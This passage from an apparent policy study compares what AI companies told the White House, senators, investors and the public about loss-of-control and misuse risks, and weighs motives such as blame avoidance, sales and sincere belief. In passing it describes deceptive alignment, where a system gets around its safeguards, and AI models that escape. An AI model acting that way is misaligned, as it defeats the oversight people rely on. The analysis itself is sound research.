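### Differences between audiences

The clearest pattern is that the same company told different audiences different things. On their own websites, in documents that De and colleagues collected by July 2025, the companies wrote about both terrorists with bioweapons and AI acting "contrary to the intent of their designers". Google described deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises that its aims conflict with its instructions and gets around the safeguards. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI also discussed loss of control in its system cards, the safety reports that come with new models. Yet the three companies' submissions to the White House in March 2025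 barely mentioned controlling AI systems.

Neither sincere belief nor better evidence explains the difference well, because executives' opinions and the available studies were the same whichever office received the letter. The interests of security officials explain it best. The comparison is rough because De and colleagues took the top 25 search results for each company and did not measure how much space each danger received. A website also has room for more subjects than a 15-page submission.

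A desire to avoid blame explains Anthropic's case well. The company faced no penalty for leaving loss of control out of its 2025 submission, but leaving it out of its 2026 share filing could have brought a lawsuit. The same caution could therefore explain why only the later document discussed it.

The industry's advertisements hardly warned voters about misuse or loss of control. This counts against the idea that extinction fears were the industry's general sales pitch, since such a pitch would be most visible in its messages to the public.

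### Differences between years

OpenAI is the best case for testing these explanations over time. In 2023, Altman described to senators AI models that escape. The company's 2025 submission and his written testimony that year did not mention them, although researchers had by then published much more evidence of deception in AI systems. If evidence had driven the company's message, the message would have put more emphasis on loss of control. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework shows that the company was still interested in the risk. The most obvious change since 2023 was the new administration.

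By contrast, lawmakers had addressed loss of control by late 2025 in the texts that *The Loss of Control Playbook* lists, including California's SB 53 and the EU's code.

A desire to protect sales can explain Altman's change of mind. OpenAI risked little when he proposed licensing in 2023, because no licensing bill was close to passing. Resistance grew in 2024, when California was considering a bill that imposed real duties. But this version of the explanation fits almost any sequence of events, since any early support for regulation can be called low-risk and any later opposition self-interested.

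Extinction talk peaked in the spring of 2023, while European officials were negotiating the AI Act, which gives the critics some support. But GPT-4 also came out that March and alarmed many people who had no stake in the Act. In 2025, when state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills, many of them about present harms, the leading companies mostly stopped talking about extinction. If they had been using fear of extinction to fend off such rules, they would have talked about it more.

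### Explanations that the public record cannot separate

A company trying to avoid blame would behave nearly the same way as one trying to protect sales. A legal duty on developers makes them responsible for harm and costs them money, so a letter opposing the duty fits both motives. Only a case in which the motives conflict would help tell them apart, such as a company accepting an expensive delay in return for protection from lawsuits. OpenAI's 2025 offer of voluntary testing in exchange for legal protection comes close to such a case, but voluntary tests cost little.

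Better evidence, as an explanation, is also hard to separate from sincere belief, since a sensible executive will worry more about well-documented dangers. Officials also prefer dangers they can measure. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick asked CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a company that sent him evidence about bioweapons could have been following its own judgement or his.

Rivalry and sincere concern can also lead companies to say the same thing. Anthropic's tests supported its complaint about DeepSeek, and the complaint was also good for its business.

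Researchers studying older industries could separate some of these motives because they had more than public statements. Dunaway used Keep America Beautiful's own documents to report what its advertising agency said the campaign was for. The equivalent for AI companies would be the drafts of a submission, including deleted passages and comments explaining the deletions.
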